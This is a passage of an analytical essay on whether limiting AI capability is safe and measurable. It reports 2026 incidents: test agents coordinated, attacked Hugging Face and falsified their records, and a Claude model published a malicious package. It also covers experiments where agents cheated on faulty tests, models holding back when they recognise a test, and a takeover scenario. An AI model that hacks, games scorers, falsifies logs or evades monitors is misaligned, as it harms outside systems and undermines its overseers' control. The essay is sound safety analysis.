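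They therefore approximate. The most popular method, density functional theory, uses the overall density of electrons instead of every combination, and its computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms. For more accurate methods, the time often grows with the fourth power or faster. The table assumes that density functional theory takes one minute for 25 carbon atoms on a computer with 128 processor cores, and that a more accurate method takes 100 minutes.

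| Atoms | Cost grows with the cube | Cost grows with the fourth power |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1 minute | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 250 | 17 hours | 1.9 years |
| 2,500 | 1.9 years | 19,000 years |
| 250,000 (about one ribosome) | 1.9 million years | 1.9 trillion years |

Each of these times is for a single arrangement of the atoms. Simulating a billionth of a second of a machine's motion requires calculating about a million arrangements.

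Machine learning greatly reduces these times. Researchers can run the quantum calculation on many small groups of atoms and train a neural network to predict the force on each atom from its neighbours. The network's computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of atoms. If it takes a thousandth of a second for 25 atoms, it takes ten seconds for 250,000, compared with 1.9 million years for the quantum calculation. Simulating a billionth of a second of movement would then take about four months, or much less on many computers at once.

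But a network trained on approximate calculations learns their errors too. It is also least reliable for arrangements of atoms unlike those in its training data, and a tool halfway through breaking a bond is probably one of them. Faster simulation is least useful for the reactions that build parts, and most useful for parts such as gears and bearings, which only have to stay stiff and turn, so small errors in the forces hardly matter.

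The silicon experiments show that a small error in a calculation can reverse its prediction. Cowie and colleagues used small molecules to estimate the strength of the two bonds that compete when the tool withdraws, and got 5.200 electronvolts for the bond between the carbon and the tool and 5.139 for the bond between the carbon and the chip. These figures implied that the chip's bond would break first and the tool would keep its carbon, but in the laboratory the tool's bond nearly always broke. A fuller simulation of the tool and the chip together gave the right result. An AI with no laboratory might not have known which of the two calculations to trust.

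The tool for removing silicon, however, supports Yudkowsky's best reply to the objection that simulation takes too much computation, which is that a designer doesn't have to predict how every molecule behaves, only to find a few designs with such wide margins that approximate calculations are good enough. Replacing germanium with carbon raised the estimated strength of the tool's bond to 5.488 electronvolts. Blue and colleagues predicted that the new tool would favour removing silicon, and they were right every time.

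He also points out that people told him in 2008 that even a superintelligence couldn't work out how proteins fold, and that AlphaFold, which is not superintelligent, has since largely done it. This is a good reason not to call a problem impossible just because the obvious calculation would take too much computing power. But AlphaFold learned from a huge collection of measured structures, and no such collection exists for nanomachines. Its success is therefore better evidence that AI can solve such problems by learning from experiments than that it can solve them without experiments.

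An AI without a laboratory would have to learn from published results, many of which are wrong because scientists sometimes use contaminated samples, leave out a step or invent data. If the AI has two ways to predict a reaction, and each agrees with a different 80% of the relevant papers, it may be unable to tell which papers are wrong without running the reaction. It could find many mistakes, and do better than a human reader, by comparing thousands of papers for signs of error and by checking fast calculations against slower, more accurate ones on small molecules. But it would still lack measurements that nobody has made.

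Engineers design some complicated things that work the first time. A good engineer can lay out a new circuit board without simulating electrons, because other people have already measured how each chip behaves. An AI could design nanomachines the same way once it had a set of well-understood parts. The difficulty is getting the first parts, which nobody has yet.

### How many experiments a superintelligence would need

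An AI might need some experiments but not decades of them. It could ask a laboratory for only the few most informative measurements, or design a first machine to test thousands of variations. Daniel Kokotajlo, who now leads the AI Futures Project, replied to titotal that the important question is whether a million superintelligences could solve the problem within a few years. He expected them to have plenty of clever ideas, but was unsure whether they would run short of experimental data or computing power first. He guessed there was a 50% chance of seeing something like an extremely powerful nanofactory, but only a 5% chance that it would use diamond-like materials.

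Even with a million superintelligences, titotal guessed, it would take longer than that. Accurate simulations take days or weeks, and people have to order parts, prepare samples and work out why the last experiment failed. An AI could build robots to do this work faster, but that would be a huge project in itself, and the AI would have to do it without nanotechnology. titotal expected Drexler's factories to take at least 60 years at the rate of research in 2023, if anyone ever built them.

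That is less pessimistic than it sounds, because hardly anyone was working on the problem in 2023. Bensinger and his colleague thought a well-funded project would probably succeed within 50 years. But forecasts in this field have a poor record. In 1999, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010.

Neither Kokotajlo nor titotal has much evidence about superintelligence, since nobody has observed one. The evidence so far favours titotal on the first tools, where a difference of about 1% between two estimated bond strengths pointed to the wrong result. But it doesn't rule out a superintelligence that needs a hundred experiments where people need a million. Such an AI would still need a laboratory, though perhaps for only a few months.

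### Proteins after AlphaFold

The protein route has more funding and more people working on it. ARIA is spending £50 million on a programme in which 11 teams will use proteins to assemble other materials. According to ARIA's *Universal Fabricators*, engineers can now predict how a protein will fold and design proteins that have never existed in nature, but they can't yet direct trillions of them to form a material large enough to hold. ARIA calls this the Protein Assembly Problem.

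The teams aim to make hollow optical fibres, membranes that extract lithium from salt water, and magnets without rare-earth elements. None of these is a machine, let alone one that copies itself. But people would learn from the programme how to get proteins to build things out of harder materials, the step after protein design on Drexler's second route.

ARIA's *Universal Fabricators Call for proposals* (2026) sets targets that show how much prediction still has to improve. By the end of the programme, simulations should predict the shape of a finished structure to within 25%, or ideally 10%, and at least seven runs in ten should give the same result. A team that met these targets might have an excellent new membrane, but an arm that places single atoms could not be off by 10%. These targets would be far too low if an AI could already design protein machines without experiments.

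Testing is slow as well. In *bbns towards universal fabricators*, the programme's director estimates that one round of designing and testing at the scale of a material would now take months, and hopes to cut this to under a week. Suppose a new material needs 40 rounds of three months each, or ten years. A more capable AI that needed half as many rounds would save five years. Cutting each round to a week without improving the AI would save more than nine years, and the more capable AI would then save only another 20 weeks.

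### What a limit would cost

If experiments set the pace, a limit on how well AI can reason would delay nanotechnology less and less as laboratories became faster. Drexler expects AI systems with focused engineering skills to be able to develop some extraordinarily powerful technologies quickly, without the broad abilities that worry Yudkowsky. People could also see what was going on, because someone has to buy the microscopes, deliver the chemicals and repair the equipment. If they looked, titotal thinks, they would have a very good chance of detecting and stopping a hostile project. Fully automated laboratories would weaken this protection, because fewer people would handle the samples.

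If design alone is enough, the useful and dangerous levels of capability are close together. An AI that could design a desktop factory from published papers could probably also design machines that let it operate without people. Nobody could check such designs by reading them, and no failed prototypes would reveal the danger. A limit low enough to be safe would then rule out this kind of nanotechnology until human scientists had done most of the work. Fewer people would die from that delay than from a delay to medicine, unless the best medicine turned out to need nanomachines.

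Which of these is true may change with time. At present, AI would probably have to experiment a great deal, because few of the parts exist. But CBN and the ARIA teams are beginning to make and measure them, and the better those parts are understood, the less a designer has to discover. The capability needed to design a nanomachine on paper will therefore fall as the science advances. A limit on AI capability that prevents such designs in 2026 might be too high to prevent them by 2040.

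## Whether AI below the limit is safe

A capability limit keeps people in control only if they can control the AI it still allows. That AI might misbehave without anyone noticing, or there might be too many copies for people to stop them all. It might also obey someone who wants to do harm, or help a company or government build AI above the limit.

### What AI agents did in the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could break into software. It started tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 found a way to message one another, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI for dangerous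 abilities.

The agents did not set out to take power. Many had impossible tasks, which the test's makers had included by mistake, and these agents looked for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they had misunderstood the scorer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

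The agents' coordination is more worrying than their goals. They divided up the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Some ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that the others could learn from the results. They also looked for ways to falsify records of their actions, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it examined. The agents meant to fool the scorer, but the human investigators had to rely on the same records.

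OpenAI never lost the power to stop the agents, but it took weeks to realise that it needed to. One of its teams had seen an agent use an unauthorised message board in late May. The people who handled a related outage in early July didn't know how much this mattered and let the tests resume after repairs. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alarm went off on 19 July, and that day the agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. The attack on Hugging Face had died down about a week earlier, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR doesn't know.

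The best reply is that OpenAI had good safeguards but wasn't using them in these tests. It was already monitoring the reasoning of most of the agents that wrote code for its staff, but not of the agents being tested. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It also found that models running with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software can be over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around them. OpenAI has since made monitoring compulsory for such tests, and in August it was still holding back its largest planned training run of this type. The evidence is strong that OpenAI could have prevented this attack, but weaker that it could prevent the next one, because it improved its monitoring after it knew what to look for.

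In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its own Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but an outside partner had connected them by mistake. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 real systems installed it.

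In its first report, in July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept stating that they were in a simulation. By September, it had decided that the models had also been reckless and had explained away good evidence that the systems were real. It found no sign that they had coordinated, hidden anything or pursued goals beyond the task. One incident happened in January, but nobody at Anthropic knew about it until August.

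Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the worst incident. One type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, would have missed it because Mythos 5's reasoning led the monitor to classify the target as simulated. Another type, which blocks harmful actions as they happen, reliably catches such behaviour.

In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 was willing to do something severely harmful about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for both Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. That is still far too high, and limiting capability would not reduce it, but the lower rate suggests that developers can make a model behave better without making it less capable.

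METR has documented dozens more incidents like these across the major AI companies, The Decoder reports. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes another case, in which British government testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it took a series of unauthorised actions there. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* says people are already losing control of AI agents, though it concedes that the incidents have done no significant damage. A fairer description is that people lost sight of the agents for a while and then regained control. Even so, limiting AI to the level of these models would be safe only if companies watched them much more closely than they did in July.

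### How many copies a budget can run

Holden Karnofsky, who has written a series of essays on the dangers of AI, thinks that AI no cleverer than people could still overpower them. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he points out that training a model takes far more computing power than running it. He estimates that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies of it for about a year, equal to 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each one.

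Karnofsky argues that switching off the computers might not stop an AI takeover, because AI planning one would mostly behave well until it had computers that people couldn't reach. For example, it might recruit human allies to rent property and servers for it. He expects some warning signs, but notes that revolutions have them too and still break out quickly once people see a chance to win. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, has described a similar scenario in which agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks.

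The weakest part of Karnofsky's argument is the assumption that AIs would coordinate. Hundreds of millions of people could overthrow almost any government if they acted together, but they rarely do, because they want different things and can't trust one another to keep a secret. Copies of one model might coordinate more easily, since they are likely to reason alike.

The attack on Hugging Face makes this assumption less far-fetched. Agents that had no instructions to cooperate formed a large team within days and waited for one another's permission to act. But OpenAI also found problems that a conspiracy against humanity would have to deal with. The agents got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. Some refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

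Epoch AI's upper estimate is that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they ran on cheap models (Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Such models are well below human level at many tasks. But the cost of running AI at any given level of capability is falling very fast, so a limit on capability would not stop the number of agents from growing.

Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of tests has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, or about 169-fold over two years. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of five- to tenfold a year. The table starts with a budget that can run 1,000 copies today.

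| Yearly fall in cost | Copies after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 5,000 | 25,000 | 125,000 |
| 10-fold | 10,000 | 100,000 | 1 million |
| 13-fold | 13,000 | 169,000 | 2.2 million |

Costs can fall faster in individual cases. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the example of a science exam on which the cost of scoring 75% fell roughly 725-fold in under 18 months. At 13-fold a year, it would have fallen only about 47-fold.

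The table probably overstates how many equally capable workers the money would buy, because a cheap model that matches an older one on an exam may be worse at a month-long project. A limit might also slow the fall in cost, because developers often train small models on the answers of a stronger one, and under a limit there would be no new stronger ones. But chips and software would still improve, so the number of copies would continue to grow.

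Running more copies of an AI makes it more likely that at least one will do something rare. If one agent in 10,000 would start an unauthorised message board, a company running 1,000 agents would have about a 10% chance of having at least one that would. With 169,000 agents, it should expect about 17. One is enough for the others to have a board to use, since a single agent set up the main board that OpenAI's agents used and the rest only had to find it.

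### What happens when agents see each other's work

Two studies from November 2026 help explain why groups can behave worse than their members. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Most agents had to solve a programming problem that came with a faulty test. Correct code would fail the test, so an agent could pass only by cheating, for example by writing code that printed the answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating, and agents could report the fault instead.

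When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams, with a shared record of each member's work, and told them that the team would accept code that passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33% cheated. Among agents who later saw in the record that a teammate's cheating had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

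In one experiment, catching cheats did not stop them from spreading. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record and still showed agents how to pass. About a third of the agents that then saw a cheat in the record cheated too.

Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. Among the other 191, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds, so one cheater led to about 57 more. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating stayed at 12%. On the next problem, none of the agents cheated.

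In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked at carelessness instead. They asked Claude models to write a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It couldn't do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the final test had sepsis, and treating the 27 needed to reach 95% would cost $4,000 each, or an average of $1,080 across all 100. The agents therefore had to choose between saving more patients and staying within the budget.

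Srinivasan and colleagues compared a single agent with a team of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the teams' programs for detecting sepsis caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's, missing about 17 more of the 28 patients. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, a weaker model, the difference was about one point. When the task was to recommend news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest difference of any model, at three points. A company can't assume that a team will be safe because a single agent is, or because the same team did well on another task.

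In the sepsis task, teams were less safe than single agents mainly because each agent kept to its own part of the job. The teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, notice that it missed sick patients and try to fix it. These differences accounted for 84% of the gap between single agents and teams. Group chats and mutual review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to put one agent in charge of safety and have the manager write down what a safe system had to do. With both in place, the teams were usually about as safe as a single agent.

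OpenAI's agents did far more than anyone had asked, and these teams did too little. Testing one copy of a model would not have revealed either problem, so a limit based on such tests could permit a group that is much more dangerous than any agent in it. But cheating on a programming test and neglecting to check a program are much less serious than the uprising Karnofsky describes. Cheating also doesn't always spread from one agent to another. When Vaid showed Claude Opus 5.5 that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, the model reported the faulty test all 84 times.

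### When AI obeys the wrong person

Perfectly obedient agents would still be dangerous if they obeyed criminals. Smith (2025) reported in *Fortune* that Anthropic had stopped attackers who were directing Claude in what the company called the first documented large cyberattack carried out mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud, surveillance and the misuse of biology.

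Biological weapons are the gravest concern, and the best experiment on them is fairly reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. One plausible reason is that laboratory work takes practice, which written advice can't replace.

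The models have improved greatly since then. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for biology and chemistry, which concerns known kinds of weapon. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher threshold, which concerns new kinds. These ratings are cautious judgements about later models, so they don't contradict the trial. Nobody has shown that a novice with Opus 5.5 would do any better in the laboratory. Regulators would learn much more about where to set a limit from repeating the trial with current models than from another written exam.

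A limit would also do little to keep permitted AI from people who would misuse it. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models that run on a home computer were a year or less behind the leading models. If that remained true, models as capable as Opus 5.5 would run on home computers by about September 2027, and their users could remove any safeguards. Under a limit, the leading models would stop improving and the open ones would catch up. A capability level that is safe in a product monitored by a company may therefore be too high for a model that anyone can download.

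A different argument is that people can't control transformative knowledge, even if they control the AI that discovered it. Suppose AI below the limit helped scientists make a virus that carried a healthy gene into the lungs without provoking the immune system. It would be an excellent treatment for cystic fibrosis, but the same knowledge might help someone design a disease. Once the scientists had published it, limiting AI would not make it secret again. The same applies to a method for building machines that copy themselves.

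This is a good reason to be careful about some discoveries, but not about most of medicine. A criminal can't do much harm with the formula for a pill that stops lung scarring. Where knowledge is dangerous, a government can still control materials and equipment, for example by requiring companies that make DNA to check what their customers order. It would have to do that whether AI or people had made the discovery, though with AI it would mainly have less time to prepare.

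Governments can misuse AI too. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) lists a few people taking over a democracy as a possible disaster, separate from misaligned AI. Rulers have always needed large numbers of officials and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders. Millions of obedient AI agents, each no more capable than an ordinary civil servant, could replace many of them. Humans would still control the AI, but most people would have no say in its use. Limiting AI's capability would not prevent this, and could make it easier if the rulers exempted themselves.

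### Using permitted AI to build forbidden AI

AI below the limit may also help people build AI that exceeds it. In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published on 18 November 2026, OpenAI estimated that its agents had completed 46% of the research tasks that staff gave them in October and that would take a person two to four hours. They did so without help, and the share was up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users.

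These figures are high but don't mean that AI can do the research by itself. Epoch AI asked in October whether AI could automate AI research and answered, "Not yet". The tasks are short, and people still choose them. If AI completes a share s of a researcher's tasks, and the researcher does the rest at the usual speed, the most that research can speed up is

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − s)

At 46%, the speed-up is about 1.9 times. This assumes that all the researcher's work consists of tasks like these and that checking the AI's results takes no time, so the true figure is probably lower. At 79%, the speed-up would be about 4.8 times. It grows increasingly fast as the remaining share of work shrinks, so a limit set only a little too high could permit much faster AI research.

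Suppose a secret project would need ten years to build AI above the limit using human researchers alone. With AI that completed 46% of the tasks, the project would need at least 5.4 years, or at least 2.1 years if the AI completed 79%. A small group could also easily afford this help if costs continued to fall 13-fold a year. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices, and at that rate of decline the same amount of help would cost about $14 a day two years later.

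The best reply is that researchers need computers as well as ideas. They have to train models to test their ideas, and the final model may need an enormous data centre however many AI assistants they have. But AI could find algorithms that need less computing power, which would let a project cross the limit with fewer chips.

It would be hard to remove an AI's ability to do AI research but keep its ability to do medical research, because both involve reading papers, writing code, planning experiments and interpreting results. A government could more easily restrict what people use the AI for, as Amodei's waiting period would. Companies that cooperate with inspectors would probably obey such a rule, but a secret project wouldn't. The limit would therefore have to be low enough that a secret project using permitted AI would still need years to build AI above it, or the government would have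 to be confident of finding the project before it succeeded.

### Why less capable AI is still less dangerous

Limiting capability still helps, because a misbehaving agent can do only as much damage as its abilities allow. OpenAI says the July attack happened because its models had become powerful, persistent and collaborative enough to exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. A much weaker model with the same tendency to cheat would probably never have left its closed environment. Amodei worries that a more capable swarm, no worse aligned than OpenAI's, could cause a catastrophe, and a capability limit is a direct way to prevent that.

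Less capable AI is also easier to understand. OpenAI's agents wrote out much of their reasoning, which let METR work out why they had joined the attack. If later models plan in ways that people can't follow, investigators will have much less evidence of why the models acted as they did.

A limit would also give people time to learn from their mistakes. Anthropic's tests before release didn't reveal how Mythos 5 would behave, partly because nobody had tried a security exercise with mixed signs of whether it was real. Anthropic has now added one. If models stopped becoming more capable, each such lesson would remain useful for years, whereas a stronger model may fail in a way the old tests don't cover.

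The growing number of copies works against this. If each year better safeguards halved the rate of serious incidents per agent but the number of agents grew 13-fold, the number of incidents would grow 6.5-fold a year. Most would be no worse than those of 2026, but large numbers of agents acting together might cause a worse one. A limit on capability alone would become less safe over time unless safeguards improved as fast as AI became cheaper. Limiting the number of copies would fix this, but would leave fewer of them to work on medicine.

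In its spring 2026 review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was "very low but not negligible". METR added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident. It didn't know that an early version of Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January, because Anthropic hadn't found out yet. That happened in a test with reduced safeguards, so METR's judgement may still have been right, but the model's record was worse than it looked.

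By September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, believed that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alarm had grown mainly because models had become capable enough for their remaining faults to matter much more. Safety methods had not got worse in those months, and by Anthropic's own measure, its newer models were less prone than earlier ones to explaining away evidence that they were doing harm.

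## Whether a limit can be measured and enforced

A company that agrees to stop making its models more capable needs a way to tell when it has reached the limit, and its competitors need a way to check. The main candidate measures are training compute, benchmark scores, tests for dangerous abilities, and log-perplexity, which is a model's average error when it predicts the next piece of a text.

### Training compute and how fast a limit on it goes out of date

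Training compute is the only one of these measures that a regulator can know before training starts, because the developer must decide in advance how many chips to use and for how long. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is a draft treaty that would limit it worldwide, borrowing from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. Under a newer draft from MIRI, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴.

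Aguirre's limit is a thousand times higher. The difference is so large because nobody knows how much training produces dangerous AI. Scher and colleagues admit this and choose a low figure to be safe.

Even the lower limit leaves room for narrow AI in medicine. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took about 2 × 10²⁰ operations to train, a fiftieth of the level at which a developer would need approval. The limit would restrict new general models much more. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, which anyone can download, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ operations, so nobody could train models like them again, though people could keep using the existing copies.

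A fixed compute limit weakens every year because developers learn to get more from the same computation. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls threefold a year. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured this on small models. It combined the public training data and model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 and compared the results on a set of fairly easy tests. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. These gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

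The table shows how large a training run would have to be, using today's methods, to match the best model a developer could train in later years under the 10²⁴ limit.

| Years from now | Needs fall 3-fold a year | Needs fall 1.9-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 1.9 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.5 × 10²⁴ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 2.4 × 10²⁵ |

Patel and Han used tiny models, and warn that better data may help large models less. They also think better designs mattered mainly by making much larger training runs possible, a benefit their measure of efficiency leaves out. The yearly averages hide sudden jumps. One estimate puts the gain from the transformer, the design behind today's language models, at about two years of ordinary progress. A regulator would have to keep lowering the limit, without knowing by how much, or restrict the research that makes training more efficient.

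### Benchmarks and tests for dangerous abilities

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, which is closer to what a limit is meant to control. But models soon master each test, and different tests can lead to different conclusions about the same models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports that one of its four measures of progress showed no acceleration when reasoning models arrived. On that measure, models had only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on.

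Whether an agent exceeds a limit also depends on how the test is scored. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) describes a benchmark on which the best coding agents pass nearly two thirds of the individual checks but fully complete only 8 of 101 tasks. A rule against agents that score above 50% would ban them if the score counted checks passed, but allow them if it counted tasks completed.

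METR measures the length of the tasks that agents can complete half the time, based on how long the tasks take an expert. According to KIberblick, this length doubles about every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase each year. If the measurement can be wrong by a factor of two either way, a regulator can distinguish the dangerous level from the useful level only if it is more than four times as high. If a cure needs agents that can do a week's work, and agents that can do a month's work are dangerous, the test can barely separate the two. At the present rate, agents would go from a week's work to a month's work in under eight months.

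Developers can test directly for dangerous abilities. In *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, O'Shei (2026) proposes that limits depend on tests of what agents do in isolated environments, such as whether they respect the boundaries of their access to a system. This is sensible to test, but the developer has to train the model first. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during this sort of test, from an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Scher and colleagues point out that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as new training, which requires much more intrusive inspections.

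A model that fails such a test may also be more capable than it appears. The testers may not have found the right instructions or tools, or the model may have recognised the test and held back. Recent models are getting better at telling tests of their alignment from tests of their abilities, often because the setting looks fake.

### What log-perplexity measures

OpenAI's chief scientist prefers to judge progress by how well a model predicts text, a measure that has stayed the same since before ChatGPT. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict an enormous amount of text, and that later methods mainly put that intelligence to use. If so, prediction quality should track progress better than any list of tasks.

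A language model reads text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". For each token, one takes the probability the model gave it and finds the negative natural logarithm. Log-perplexity is the average of these:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(probability of each correct token)

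Suppose that after "I", a model gives "really" a probability of 10%, then gives "like" 40% and "chocolate" 5%. The three errors are 2.30, 0.92 and 3.00, and their average is 2.07. A better model that gave the same words 20%, 50% and 10% would average 1.54. Perplexity is *e* raised to this average, which is 7.9 for the weaker model. On average, that model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among about eight equally likely tokens.

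OpenAI measured its models on some of its own computer code, which none of them had seen in training. Code is much more predictable than conversation, so the scores are lower than in the example. KIberblick lists the scores and the abilities Pachocki associates with them. The middle column converts each score into the typical probability the model gave the correct token (strictly, the geometric mean).

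| Log-perplexity | Typical probability | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 (current models) | Over 45% | Large advances in computer security and mathematics |
| About 0.76 (a newer model) | 47% | Groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, Pachocki expects |

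Pachocki writes that soon after OpenAI switched to the model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks something similar could happen in AI research as early as 2027, and doubts that alignment and monitoring would advance as quickly. He therefore wants developers to agree on the kind of stepped limit that Altman and Brockman proposed soon afterwards, defined by log-perplexity and other measurements. Passing a step might require a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning.

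### How soon models could reach 0.70

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. They left an unreleased internal model out of the fit.

A model at 0.76 has to improve by 0.06 to reach the top of Pachocki's range and by 0.08 to reach the bottom. At the later rate of 0.156 a year, that takes 4.6 months (0.06 ÷ 0.156 = 0.38 years) and 6.2 months (0.08 ÷ 0.156 = 0.51 years). The table also includes results for the earlier rate and for the average rate since GPT-3.5, a fall of 0.23 in about four years. Its dates start from November 2026, when OpenAI published the figures. The model at 0.76 already existed by then, so the true dates could be a little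 earlier.

| Yearly fall | Reaches 0.70 | Reaches 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.156 (since February 2026) | April 2027 | Late May 2027 |
| 0.058 (average since GPT-3.5) | End of 2027 | Spring 2028 |
| 0.022 (before February 2026) | Summer 2029 | Summer 2030 |

The later rate comes from only a few models over less than a year. METR has since said the fall was four to ten times as fast as before, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

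The bend may also have a mundane cause. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Greg Brockman described the model OpenAI finished around March 2026 in much the same way. If gw is right, the fast rate will end once OpenAI has caught up, and the average rate is probably the better guide.

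The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of the measurement. OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of code. Newer models might also have trained on more code like OpenAI's, which would improve their scores without making them better at much else. Anthropic's figures are some evidence against this. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives the company's own curve, and METR thinks that it too has fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear. Anthropic measured its models on different data, so a quirk of OpenAI's code can't explain both curves. Techkoll reports that Anthropic's scores kept improving while OpenAI's were nearly flat, which fits gw's account well.

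So the April date is possible but probably too early. Even at the average rate, developers would have only about a year to agree on a limit at 0.70, less than most treaties take.

### What log-perplexity misses

The most damaging objection is that log-perplexity describes a model after pretraining and does not reflect what developers do to it afterwards. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares GPT-4o with o3, a reasoning model. Their log-perplexity was about the same, but GPT-4o scored 127 on an index of general capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks.

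Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) makes the same point over a longer period. GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 and had about the same perplexity. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's perplexity, the agreement would have stopped the larger GPT-4.5 but allowed most of what OpenAI released up to GPT-5.2, including its first reasoning models.

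Such a limit could make AI more dangerous at a given level of capability. According to Lorica, Anthropic warns that it would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. Reinforcement learning makes models persist towards a result, so the limit would steer developers towards agents and away from models that merely know more. For medicine, one would mostly want models that know more, not agents.

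The mismatch also appears in the other direction. Log-perplexity has fallen much faster in 2026, but Techkoll reports no matching change in trend in two indices of general capability, METR's and Epoch AI's. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer to work through a problem. A model that is better at this can score higher on a benchmark without predicting text any better. If this hypothesis is right, a regulator would need at least two measures of capability.

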